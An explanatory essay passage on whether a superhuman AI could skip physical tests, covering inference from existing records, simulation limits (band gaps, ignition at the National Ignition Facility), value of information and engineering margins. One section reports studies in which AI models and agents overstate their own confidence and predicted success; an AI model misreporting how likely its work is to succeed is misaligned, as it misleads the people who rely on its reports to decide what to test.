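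The chemist Linus Pauling tried this kind of inference twice. In 1951 he and his colleagues worked out the alpha helix, a common shape in proteins, largely from the known lengths and angles of chemical bonds. Two years later he and Robert Corey used a similar approach on DNA, with poor X-ray pictures, and published a structure with three strands instead of two. The rules about bonds were enough to find the alpha helix but not the structure of DNA, and Pauling evidently couldn't tell that the second case was different.

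### What people have left in their data

None of this shows that people already infer nearly everything they could from what they know. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that prediction can have limits even if humans are far from reaching them.

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is good evidence that much can be inferred from existing records. It learned from structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Biologists had the same archive for years but could not predict shapes nearly as well. GraphCast learned to forecast the weather from old weather data in much the same way. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, count both as major successes, but observe that such systems predict without offering a clear theory. They also argue that these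 methods do best where data are plentiful, while the deepest advances in physics have often begun where data were scarce or misunderstood.

Engineers can often rely on predictions without a theory behind them. A foundry, for example, doesn't need to know why a certain pouring temperature prevents cracks. But when a design goes outside the range of conditions the data cover, a pattern may stop holding, and a theory can help show where. Current AI seems to be weaker at theory than at prediction. *EurekaBench* (2026) gave AI agents long series of experiments in areas such as plasma physics and the flow of ice shelves, and asked them to find the mechanism behind what they observed. The agents beat human scientists at predicting results but did much worse at drawing scientific insights from them. However, this finding applies to the agents of 2026, and even a barely superhuman AI would by definition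 have closed the gap.

General relativity supports Yudkowsky's side better than his example of a falling apple. Shalyt and colleagues describe how Einstein began with abstract principles of symmetry, found a theory that satisfied them, and only then looked for evidence. In November 1915 he showed that his theory accounted for the extra turning of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about since 1859. The theory remained a strong hypothesis, supported by careful thought and old measurements, until the eclipse expeditions sent to test it reported in 1919. titotal's objection still holds, because the old measurements came from generations of telescope work that a webcam could not have replaced, though a modern AI would have the telescope records.

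Luuk replies that discoveries made by reasoning become knowledge only when an experiment confirms them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk's claim is partly a matter of definition, since he counts only experimentally verified propositions as facts. Engineers often act on predictions that have not been verified this way. If an AI is 95% sure how a new bracket will bend, the firm may reasonably make the bracket a bit thicker and go ahead. The Higgs boson is also an extreme case, because the test required one of the largest machines ever built.

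Scientists can also find new results by connecting findings from papers that nobody has read together. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) traces this approach to the information scientist Don Swanson. In 1986 Swanson noticed that one group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson needed only these published findings to suggest treating the syndrome with fish oil. Testing the idea still required a trial, and a small one in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients with one form of the condition.

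Google's AI Co-Scientist does something similar on a larger scale. Genewein and colleagues describe it as using many AI agents in tournaments between hypotheses to look for new uses for existing drugs. According to *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), laboratories later confirmed selected predictions. This is evidence that AI can get new and correct physical results from old literature. It is weaker evidence about how often an engineer could skip the test, because that depends on how many of the predictions would have failed, which can't be determined from a few selected successes.

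AI has gone further in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory. Shalyt and colleagues cite an internal OpenAI model that disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, using techniques from two fields. Some engineering problems are nearly as self-contained. Suppose a firm wants a steel heat exchanger in a shape nobody has built, to carry clean water at ordinary pressures. Handbooks give the properties of steel and water under these conditions, and engineers know the equations well. The published record may already be enough to work out a good design, and a better reasoner would do so sooner. Many such designs probably remain unmade only because nobody has had time to work them out.

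### Records that nobody publishes

Published papers contain only part of what people have written down. A foundry may keep years of furnace temperatures, inspection photographs and notes about rejected castings that never appear in a journal. Luuk defines an AI's starting knowledge as whatever it can read with the access it has, and treats getting more permissions and running more experiments as separate ways to learn more. Once a firm agrees to share its logs, the AI might read them in an afternoon, but it cannot shorten a furnace test that has to run for 300 hours. Getting the agreement may take longer than reading the logs, especially if they belong to a competitor.

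Records of failure are likely to be especially useful. If a journal reports only the recipes that worked, readers learn little about where those recipes stop working. In 2016 chemists at Haverford College and their colleagues reported that they had trained a machine-learning model on reactions from old laboratory notebooks, including many unpublished failures. When they tried to make new crystals with ingredients they had not used before, the model's suggested conditions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. Access to the Moscow notebooks would also have spared the Glasgow physicists their three weeks with a poor sapphire crystal.

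No quantity of sensor logs can separate the effects of two factors that always changed together. Suppose the foundry's night shift always uses furnace B and a new type of sand, while the day shift always uses furnace A and the old sand. More night castings crack. If the effects of the furnace and the sand simply add up, the AI can estimate their total from the logs, but not how much each contributes. Ten more years of logs would make that total more precise, but the AI would be just as unsure whether to replace the furnace or the sand. A few castings made in furnace B with the old sand would separate the two effects. titotal makes the same point about the apples and the wind, that somebody has to isolate the variables.

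In practice, the situation is usually a little better than this, because factories don't always keep to their routines. If the new sand runs out one night, the log will contain a small accidental experiment, which a busy manager would probably miss but an AI that reads every line would notice. If an AI could have compared the Los Alamos log of memory errors in a Cray-1 with logs from similar computers at sea level, it might even have noticed more errors at high altitude and suspected particles from the atmosphere.

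Interviews can bring out some tacit knowledge. A technician may explain a trick that nobody has asked about before, and an AI could ask about every step of the job. It would learn less about things the technician does correctly without noticing. Someone building an early laser wouldn't have mentioned the short lead on the capacitor if they had never realised that its length mattered. Video of people at work would show the short lead, but not how firmly a hand is pressing.

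For the imaginary jet engine, the AI could use maintenance logs to learn how the foundry's earlier blades aged in ordinary exhaust, and X-ray scans to find the larger pores in each new blade. These records might narrow its estimate of a blade's life from between 100 and 10,000 hours to between 200 and 2,000 (both ranges are invented), so it still couldn't be sure that a blade would last the 300 hours the firm needs. And if the new gas mixture starts a chemical reaction that no earlier engine has produced, the logs will contain no record of it.

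## How far simulation can replace physical tests

If there is no record of how the engine's new gas mixture attacks the blades, the AI could try a *simulation*, a calculation that predicts how a physical system will behave without anyone building it. The physics is known, but nobody can solve the equations exactly for anything as big as a blade. Engineers use approximations instead, and a merely superhuman AI would have to use them too. How many tests it could skip depends on how wrong the approximations are and whether it can tell when they are wrong.

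### Why nobody solves the equations exactly

The Schrödinger equation describes how the electrons in a molecule or crystal behave. Every electron repels every other one, so the AI can't solve for them one at a time. It has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. On a very coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all, one electron requires 1,000 numbers, two require a million, and N electrons require 10³ᴺ.

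One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Storing their state on this coarse grid would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each additional electron would multiply the memory needed by a thousand.

Chemists have cleverer methods that come very close to the exact answer for small molecules, but the computing time they need also rises steeply. The best-known one takes about 128 times as long when the molecule doubles in size.

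For larger systems, most researchers use density functional theory. They calculate only how densely electrons fill each point in space, rather than tracking every arrangement of the electrons. On the coarse grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, explain that the theory is exact in principle, but that one part of it, the exchange-correlation functional, remains unknown. This functional is a rule that turns the density into the energy of the electrons' more intricate quantum interactions. Researchers have proposed hundreds of approximations to it, and often choose one based on which did best on similar problems.

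### The price of a band gap

Calculating a crystal's band gap shows how greater accuracy can require more computation. The simplest approximation, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they were spread evenly through space. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, N³. A more accurate method, called GW, accounts for how the other electrons rearrange when one is added or removed, and its computing time grows as N⁴.

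Suppose a supercomputer with 128 processor cores takes one minute to run LDA on 100 electrons. That is a typical number of electrons for a simple oxide with about ten atoms in its repeating unit, counting only the outer ones. If LDA and GW differ only in how their running times grow with system size, which is a simplification, GW takes N times as long.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
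| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours 40 minutes | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

An AI with a million times more computing power could finish the 19,000-year calculation in a week, but a GW calculation with 100,000 electrons would take it about 190 years.

The extra time improves accuracy. LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more, and usually underestimates it. In a comparison published in 2006, a quick version of GW did much better but still missed by 20% or more for some crystals. A fuller version was close for many of them, but was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, which is one of the simplest crystals. None of these methods can guarantee an error below 1% for a material that nobody has measured.

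Such calculations are still useful to materials scientists, who rarely need accuracy to within 1%. A team looking for a new semiconductor might start with 10,000 candidates, discard 90% of them with a fast calculation, run a slower one on the rest, and make the best ten in a laboratory. The team then has to make only ten crystals instead of 10,000, but it never finds out about the good materials that the fast calculation discarded.

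### What machine learning has changed

A neural network can learn the typical errors of a quick calculation and correct them. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026) did this in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, using 752 materials with laboratory-measured band gaps. On a benchmark of 132 materials, the correction cut the average error of a common quick method from 1.13 electronvolts to 0.41. The most accurate version of GW, a more demanding method, had an error of 0.28 but took at least a thousand times more computation. Some of the 132 materials were also in the training data, and on the others the corrected error was 0.48.

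An error of 0.41 electronvolts is more than a third of silicon's band gap. The best single-layer solar cells need a gap of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 electronvolts. Carvalho and colleagues tested the corrected calculation on 73 materials with measured gaps in this range, using models that had not been trained on those materials. It put only 31 of the 73 in the range, so a firm that used it to pick candidates would have discarded more than half of the materials with suitable gaps. The correction is also less reliable for materials with very wide gaps, such as magnesium oxide.

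The predictions got worse when the team trained on a larger set of 3,619 materials with less trustworthy measurements. Even good laboratories typically disagreed by about 0.1 electronvolts where several had measured the same material. Some of that disagreement probably comes from differences between the samples, which no calculation on an ideal crystal can predict.

Other researchers have used machine learning to find a better exchange-correlation functional. Luise and colleagues trained Microsoft's functional, Skala, on about 400,000 energy differences, mostly calculated with near-exact methods. On a standard set of chemical problems, Skala's average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, slightly lower than that of the best conventional functionals of a type that needs more computation. Chemists usually want an error below about 1 kilocalorie per mole before they trust a calculation to predict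 an experiment.

The difference between 1 and 2.8 can matter a lot, because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier E that the molecules have to cross:

rate ∝ e^(−E/RT)

Here T is the temperature and R is a constant. At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 5, and an error of 2.8 by a factor of more than 100. In a turbine at 1,300 kelvin, an error of 2.8 makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of only about 3. In the firm's engine, that could still mean a blade lasts 200 hours instead of 600.

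Skala's training data came from computer calculations, so an AI could produce more without a laboratory. This works only if what holds for small molecules also holds for the larger systems engineers care about. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (Abdallah, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skala does not yet handle crystals and that good training data for solids are much harder to obtain.

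Abdallah and colleagues' own functional covers molecules, metals and the surfaces where the two meet. They tested it on an old problem, predicting where carbon monoxide binds to platinum. Experiments show that at low coverage the molecule sits on top of a single platinum atom, but the standard functionals place it in the hollow between several atoms. The new functional predicted the correct site and an accurate binding energy, even after they removed all data on solid platinum and its surfaces from the training set.

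This is good evidence that a simulation can correctly predict a material's behavior without data on that material, although everyone already knew the answer. When nobody knows the answer, different functionals can give very different predictions. Abdallah and colleagues mention that the choice of functional can change the predicted rate of ammonia synthesis up to a hundredfold.

Machine-learned interatomic models go further and leave out the electrons. They predict the forces on each atom directly from the positions of its neighbours, and the computing time usually grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. Meta's UMA models, released in 2025, were trained on about half a billion arrangements of atoms. But the training data for such models mostly come from density functional theory, and Luise and colleagues warn that the models inherit its errors. The models can also add their own.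 In 2025 materials scientists at Berkeley reported that three popular models predicted materials to be softer than they are, because the training data mostly contained atoms close to their resting positions. Many of the important atoms in a cracking turbine blade are far from their resting positions.

### From femtoseconds to 300 hours

Even with a perfect interatomic model, simulating the whole blade test would take far too long. These models advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, because atoms vibrate so fast that much longer steps give meaningless results. A 300-hour furnace test takes less than two weeks, but that is about a million seconds, or 10²¹ steps. Each step needs the positions from the one before, so the steps must run in order, and adding processors can speed up each step only to a limit. At a million steps per second, the simulation would take about 34 million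 years.

Engineers get around this by combining simulations at several scales. For the blade, an AI might use an interatomic model to calculate how fast sulphur from the gas moves along the boundaries between metal grains. It could put that rate into a coarser model of how the corroded layer thickens, then use the thickness in a third model of how cracks grow. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* describes a similar approach in drug research, where machine learning selects the interesting parts of a coarse simulation to simulate in more detail. This extended the simulated time from nanoseconds to milliseconds. The blade test is about a billion times longer than a millisecond, so the blade would need much coarser models.

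Each coarser model leaves things out, which was Kelly's objection to simulation. If sulphur also forms a compound that melts at the blade's working temperature, and the AI left melting out of the middle model, the final estimate of the blade's life could be far too high. A careful AI could reduce this risk by using the interatomic model to predict which compounds are likely to form.

### Searching for the simulator's mistakes

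An AI would use simulation to choose among designs as well as to check them, and this makes errors in the simulator more harmful. Suppose the AI scores 10,000 equally good designs using a simulator whose random errors have a standard deviation of 5%. The errors cancel out when averaged over all the designs, but the AI picks the design with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error in its favor. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of the 10,000 is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen design will look about 19% better than it is.

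The more designs a designer compares, the more it will overestimate the best one if it takes the top score at face value. The top scorer among 100 equally good designs looks about 13% better than it is, and the top scorer among a million looks about 24% better.

The AI can correct for selection if it knows roughly how large the simulator's errors are. Suppose now that the designs do differ in quality, with a standard deviation of τ, and that the simulator's error has a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of a design's real quality is

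average + (score − average) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If τ and σ are both 5%, the winner among 10,000 designs scores about 27% above the average. Half of that is luck, so its expected real advantage is about 14%. That is still much better than a random pick, but a plan that assumed the full 27% would fall short.

This correction assumes that the simulator is about equally reliable for every design. Often it isn't, because a search drifts towards unusual designs, for which simulators tend to be least reliable. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a system for braking a landing aircraft with a cable. The program produced a design that applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's memory and registered as zero. The design got a perfect score for braking gently, although it would have torn a real plane apart.

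Learned simulators can fail in a similar way without any bug. An early version of the functional that Abdallah and colleagues trained had an average error of 3.20 kilocalories per mole when they supplied electron densities from older methods. In normal use, the software searches for the density with the lowest energy under the new functional. This search led to densities unlike those in the training data, and the error rose to 4.48. One round of retraining on the densities the model had produced closed the gap. The researchers could do this because they had accurate reference energies for the same molecules, whereas a turbine designer would have to get the equivalent data from tests.

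A second simulator can also catch such errors. If its errors are independent of the first one's, its score for the winning design will be right on average, because nobody used that score to choose the design. But two simulators often share errors, for instance because both were trained on the same density functional calculations. If half the variance in each one's errors comes from a common source, the second simulator will still make the winner among the 10,000 equally good designs look almost 10% too good.

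The most reliable check is to build and test a few of the designs. The firm could make the 20 highest-scoring brackets and bend them until they break, which is much less work than testing 10,000. The AI could also use any large difference between the measured and simulated strengths to find where its simulator needs fixing. Testing the brackets might take a few days, but testing blades would take as long as they have to stay in the furnace.

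### Why a rough simulation may be enough

People who expect simulation to replace most tests mainly argue that a design that works usually doesn't depend on fine detail, rather than that simulation will become exact. For example, a bridge can be safe without a forecast of every gust. Engineers look up the strength of a steel in a table, or pull a sample until it breaks, and use the result in thousands of calculations about bridges and cars. An AI that can choose among many designs could favour those that would still work if the simulation were off by 10%.

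That freedom is smaller when the firm needs the last few per cent of performance. A hotter jet engine burns less fuel for the same power, so designers make engines run close to the limit of what the metal can stand. An engine designed to tolerate every error in the simulation might be too heavy or burn too much fuel to sell.

Optimists also argue that simulations need less data than they seem to. A program that learns directly from records of cracked blades has to learn a separate pattern for each alloy, shape and temperature. In a simulation, every nickel atom obeys the same rules, so a few numbers fitted to simple experiments can describe a blade with more than 10²⁴ atoms. The platinum result supports this, since the exchange-correlation functional should be the same for all materials and its designers could learn it from materials other than platinum. But the argument applies only to what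 the parts have in common, such as how nickel atoms behave, and not to what varies between them, such as where the foundry left pores.

The essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* against the idea that mathematical hardness will keep AI weak. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern finding the exact best answer in the worst case, which people seldom need to do. In the shortest-route problem, for example, researchers had by 2007 found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Eliminating the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computing, and a delivery company wouldn't notice the difference.

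Gwern adds that people can often change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can manage well if someone puts barcodes on the floor. Similarly, an AI that cannot calculate how a new alloy will corrode could use an old alloy that people have already measured, or coat the blade so that the gas never touches it.

This is a strong reply to the claim that 10⁸⁴ numbers settle the matter, but the comparison with routes is less reassuring than it looks. Mathematicians can calculate a length that no tour could beat, so they know how close their answer is to the best one even if they never find it. Density functional theory provides no such limit on its error. To find out how far off a calculated band gap is, researchers have to compare it with a real crystal or run a calculation that needs much more computing.

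Aircraft makers already replace most physical tests with simulation in areas they understand well. Boeing physically tested 77 wing designs for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. But in 2009 a load test on the ground damaged the 787's structure where the wing joins the body. Boeing's computer models had not predicted the damage, and the first flight slipped by about six months.

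### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser at Lawrence Livermore in California, is a much harder case for simulation. It fires 192 beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The heated cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the outside of a tiny capsule and drive the rest inwards. If the hydrogen inside becomes hot and dense enough, fusion reactions heat it further and release more energy than the laser delivered, which is called ignition.

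Simulations had suggested that the National Ignition Facility would release up to 100 times as much energy as its laser put in, according to Science News' *Ignition Failed*. In 2009 the facility's officials confidently said that they would demonstrate ignition by September 30, 2012, but they missed the deadline.

*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised what outside reviewers told the US Energy Department that summer. The laser and measuring instruments worked very well, but the simulations had predicted that the existing designs would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially. They did neither, which revealed "a significant lack of fidelity" in the simulations. One problem was that material from the capsule's shell mixed into the fuel and spoiled the reaction when the implosion went faster than about 300 kilometres per second, short of the goal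 of 370. The team had also been adjusting the simulated X-rays by up to 60%, without a physical reason, to make the simulated implosion match the measurements. A better description of how the shell material responds to pressure reduced the adjustment to about 20%.

The reviewers worried most that the simulations had become of little use for choosing the next experiments. Choosing experiments is what an AI would most want a simulator for, and the facility badly needed that help because it could run so few.

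The simulations were wrong even about shots that had already happened. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that detailed reconstructions had consistently overpredicted the yields by factors of three to ten. For one shot in March 2012, a one-dimensional simulation gave 125 times as many neutrons as the instruments counted, and the best published two-dimensional simulation gave 15 times as many. A new three-dimensional simulation reduced this to 1.5 times the measured count by including effects that later experiments had identified. The X-rays hit the capsule less evenly than the designers had expected, and the thin plastic membrane holding it in place disturbed the implosion more than they had expected.

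Explaining an old result is easier than predicting a new one. According to Physics Today, the Energy Department still did not know in 2016 whether the National Ignition Facility could ever reach ignition. In August 2021, a shot there released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from about 1.9 megajoules of laser light. When the team repeated the shot, they got very different results because small flaws in the capsules and small variations in the laser had large effects.

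These repeats gave the modellers their first record of how much could go wrong between shots that were meant to be identical. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes how they used it. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs such as the unevenness of the X-rays and the amount of mixing. Then they trained a neural network to imitate the simulations, because the next step would need about a million runs. For each real shot, they looked for the inputs that reproduced the instruments' measurements. This gave them an estimate of what had gone wrong inside each capsule, and they combined the estimates into a distribution of likely faults.

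The next design used a thicker capsule and 2.05 megajoules of laser energy. The team had as little as two weeks to make a prediction, not enough time for another 30,000 simulations, so it ran a few dozen at carefully chosen settings and adjusted the neural network to fit them. It then applied the distribution of faults from the old shots to the new design and counted how often the design still ignited.

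Published accounts give different probabilities for the forecast of fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports a probability above 70% and describes the prediction as made before the experiment. Kustowski and colleagues give 48%. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives 50.2% and says the team showed its forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the experiment. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition* also puts the forecast at around 50%, and says it was made a week ahead.

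An interview with Kelli Humbird, one of the modellers, probably explains the difference. She told Gizmodo she was pleased that later changes to the model's physics had raised the forecast from 50% to 70%. The article, *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, gives the later figure as 74%. So the forecast the team made without knowing the result was most likely about 50%.

A chance of about 50% was still much better than the 2021 design's, which the same method put at only 7% or 17%, depending on the account. On December 5, 2022, the new design released 3.15 megajoules, about 2.3 times the 2021 record and within the team's forecast of two to three times.

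One success is weak evidence about whether the right figure was 50% or 74%, since it favours 74% by only about 1.5 to 1. It favours 50% over 17% by about 3 to 1, which isn't overwhelming either, and Humbird herself said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Later shots with the same design provided better evidence, and Kustowski and colleagues found that they were in line with the forecast.

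A superhuman AI working in 2009 could probably have avoided some of the early mistakes. The engineers knew that a membrane held the capsule, so a more thorough designer might have simulated its effect before anyone fired the laser. A well-calibrated AI might also have refused to promise ignition by 2012, because the implosion was so far from anything the simulations had been validated against. It seems less likely that the AI could have calculated how much the capsules and the laser would vary from shot to shot, though inspecting the capsules and test-firing the laser would have helped.

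Simulation is also unusually unreliable at the facility, because an implosion magnifies small flaws and few other experiments reach the same conditions. A simulation of a bracket or heat exchanger is likely to be much more accurate. Even at the facility, though, the modellers could see that the new design was promising before it was tested. To do so, they needed results from the 2021 shot and its repeats, and a simulation good enough to apply those results to a slightly thicker capsule.

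## When a missing fact leads to a costly error

A missing fact doesn't by itself cause a costly error. When the National Ignition Facility fired its new design in December 2022, nobody knew exactly what flaws the capsule had, but the forecast of about a 50% chance of ignition allowed for them. If the shot had failed, the laboratory would have lost one capsule and gained some data, and no cheaper test could have shown whether the design would work.

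SpaceX was prepared to lose the full Starship rocket on its first launch, in April 2023. Elon Musk had put the chance of reaching orbit at about 50%, and SpaceX blew the rocket up about four minutes after lift-off, after it began to tumble. The costly error was launching before finishing a water-cooled steel plate to protect the ground. The exhaust dug a crater under the launch mount and flung out lumps of concrete. SpaceX had gone ahead without the plate because the concrete had survived an earlier engine firing at about half thrust, and the engineers wrongly thought they knew how it would behave at full thrust.

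### What a test is worth

Suppose a new part has a 20% chance of a failure that would cost $10 million. If the firm installs it without checking, the expected loss is $2 million. A $200,000 test would reveal any fault in time for a free fix, so a firm that runs the test loses only the $200,000. The *value of information* is the reduction in expected loss from learning a fact before deciding. Here it is $2 million, ten times the price of the test.

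If p is the chance of failure, L the loss and c the cost of the test, a test like this is worth running when

p × L > c.

In the example, the test is worth running whenever p is above 2%. An AI that wrongly puts the chance at 1% calculates an expected loss of $100,000 and skips the test. Its arithmetic is correct, but on average the decision costs the firm $1.8 million. The error comes more from overconfidence than from ignorance, because an AI that knew nothing about the part and guessed 50% would have run the test and avoided the loss.

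Too little confidence usually costs less than too much. An AI that puts the risk at 60% will run the test, just as it would at 20%. If the true risk is 1%, the test wastes $100,000 on average.

Even a perfectly calibrated AI would skip some tests, because delay also costs money. If the test takes a month and each day of delay costs $100,000, testing costs about $3.2 million in total, which is more than the expected loss of $2 million from skipping it. The firm would be right to skip the test, and would still lose $10 million one time in five. Good judgement therefore reduces physical failures but doesn't eliminate them, especially on urgent projects.

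### How well current models judge their own confidence

If an AI is well calibrated, about one in 100 of the parts it calls 99% safe will fail. Current models are often overconfident by about as much as the AI in the example. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a rating of 90 or more, its average rating was about 98, but only about 82% of those answers were right, so it treated a risk of error of about 18% as if it were about 2%. Anthropic's model was much better calibrated. Across all six labs, 120 of the models' 167 wrong answers had confidence ratings of 80 or above.

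AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can be less well calibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Telling the agents to look for bugs in the work is easy and gave the best calibration. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that more information also reduced agents' overestimates of their own results.

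Overconfident estimates can still be useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model greatly overestimated its chances, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it did settle. An engineering firm with a similar AI could spend its test budget on the parts the AI was least sure about, without trusting the probabilities themselves.

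*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on logical reasoning but underconfident on some science questions, and that their confidence didn't fall enough as tasks got harder. In engineering, an AI with this last fault would be most overconfident about the most difficult parts of the work.

A superhuman AI could usually be right and still be poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a wrong answer scores 0.98 at 99% confidence but 0.36 at 60%. Two models beat the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, though newer models were not always better.

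People can adjust for a model's overconfidence if it is consistent. If events the model calls 98% likely happen 82% of the time, people can read its "98%" as 82%. But they need a long record of similar cases to work out that adjustment, and a firm building a new kind of engine doesn't have that record.

### How risk compounds

Small risks add up quickly when a machine contains many new parts. If n parts must all work, and each works independently with probability q, the machine works with probability qⁿ.

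| Chance that each part works | All 20 parts work | All 100 parts work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An AI that thinks each of a machine's 20 parts is 99% reliable, when the true figure is 95%, will expect the machine to work about 82% of the time. The machine will actually work about 36% of the time, so an error of four percentage points about each part leads to an error of 46 points about the whole machine.

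Designers can avoid much of this risk by using few new parts. If 17 of the 20 are proven parts that work 99.9% of the time and only three are new ones at 95%, the machine works 84% of the time. Designers can also test the new parts separately before assembling the machine. If all 20 are new and the tests catch nine tenths of the faults in time to fix them, each part's reliability rises from 95% to 99.5% and the machine's rises from 36% to 90%.

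The formula applies only if the faults are independent. If the AI got the properties of all 20 parts from one wrong table, the parts may all work or all fail together. The chance that everything works is then higher than 36%, but failures are harder to contain.

### Margins, backups and staged tests

Engineers allow for facts they don't know by making things stronger than they expect to need. Aircraft structures, for example, generally have to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect in service.

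How much a safety margin protects also depends on whether the AI knows how accurate its predictions are. Suppose a bracket must hold 100 kilonewtons and the AI designs it to hold 150. If the errors in its strength predictions have a standard deviation of 10%, or 15 kilonewtons, the load is 3.3 standard deviations below the predicted strength, and about one bracket design in 2,300 fails. If the standard deviation is really 30%, about one in eight fails. An AI that knew its predictions were this inaccurate would make the bracket thicker or pull a few samples until they broke.

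A wider safety margin on a bridge mostly means more steel. An aircraft has to carry the extra weight on every flight, and a rocket with generous margins everywhere might not reach orbit.

A backup can also protect against a fault nobody has identified. If each of two pumps fails 5% of the time, independently, both fail only 0.25% of the time. But if a fifth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as dirty oil, both fail about 1.2% of the time. In 1989 a disk in the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner burst during a flight over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. The disk's titanium had contained a flaw since it was made, and inspectors had missed the crack that grew from it.

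Staged tests start with small, cheap versions of the product. The jet engine firm could heat a sliver of alloy in the new gas mixture, then heat a whole blade, and then run an engine on a stand. If each stage catches 70% of the remaining faults, only 2.7% of the original faults are left after three stages, and most of the failures will have destroyed slivers and blades rather than engines. Testing in stages takes time because each stage usually has to wait for the one before. Some faults also appear only in the complete engine.

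### One attempt at the ramp

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, runs a workshop exercise about succeeding on the first try. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes it through two characters based on real participants. A metal ball will roll down a toy-car ramp and off a table, and players must place a cup on the floor where it will land. They can measure anything and do partial runs, but they get only one full run.

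The first character, Alison, works from theory. She converts the ball's height into speed, gets 3.4 metres per second, and calculates that it will land 0.8 metres away. Then she remembers that some of the energy goes into making the ball spin. For a solid ball that rolls without slipping, that share is two sevenths, which lowers the speed and the distance by about 15%. Alison corrects for it, checks her arithmetic, and misses the cup completely. She had noticed that the ramp bends, but decided that this couldn't matter much and was too hard to calculate.

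Robert, a surgeon who remembers little physics, drops the ball on camera and checks that it falls as the textbook predicts. He films it rolling to the bottom of the ramp, where someone stops it, and sees the ramp flex. He realises he doesn't need a theory of the bending, because he can measure the ball's final speed from the video. He films several more runs to check that the speed is consistent, then moves the cup half an inch further out on a hunch. The ball lands in the cup but knocks it over.

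Robert succeeded by finding one measurable quantity that included the effects of everything he didn't understand. The engine firm could do the same by measuring how much strength a blade loses in the furnace, without working out which chemical reaction weakens it.

One reader who runs similar workshops thought the solution felt like cheating, because the rules seemed to forbid rolling the ball all the way down the ramp. The reader asked whether anyone could succeed without doing that, and Wentworth replied that it seemed much harder. So the exercise is good evidence that partial tests can replace a full rehearsal, but only where the tests come close to the real conditions. Robert's ball rolled down the actual ramp at full speed, and he only had to calculate its simple fall through the air.

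### The de Havilland Comet

The designers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, tested its cabin before it entered service in 1952 and again in 1953, but the results misled them. The cabin held air at much higher pressure than the thin air outside, so every flight stretched the metal skin a little. De Havilland's engineers designed the cabin to withstand two and a half times its working pressure and tested a section at twice the working pressure. In 1953 they pressurised a section repeatedly to see how it would age. It cracked at the corner of a window after about 16,000 cycles.

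In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba after about 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. Investigators had not yet found the cause, so the airline made some 60 changes to protect the planes against every possible cause they could think of, including engine fires. Flights resumed in March. About two weeks later a second Comet, which had made only about 900 pressurised flights, broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

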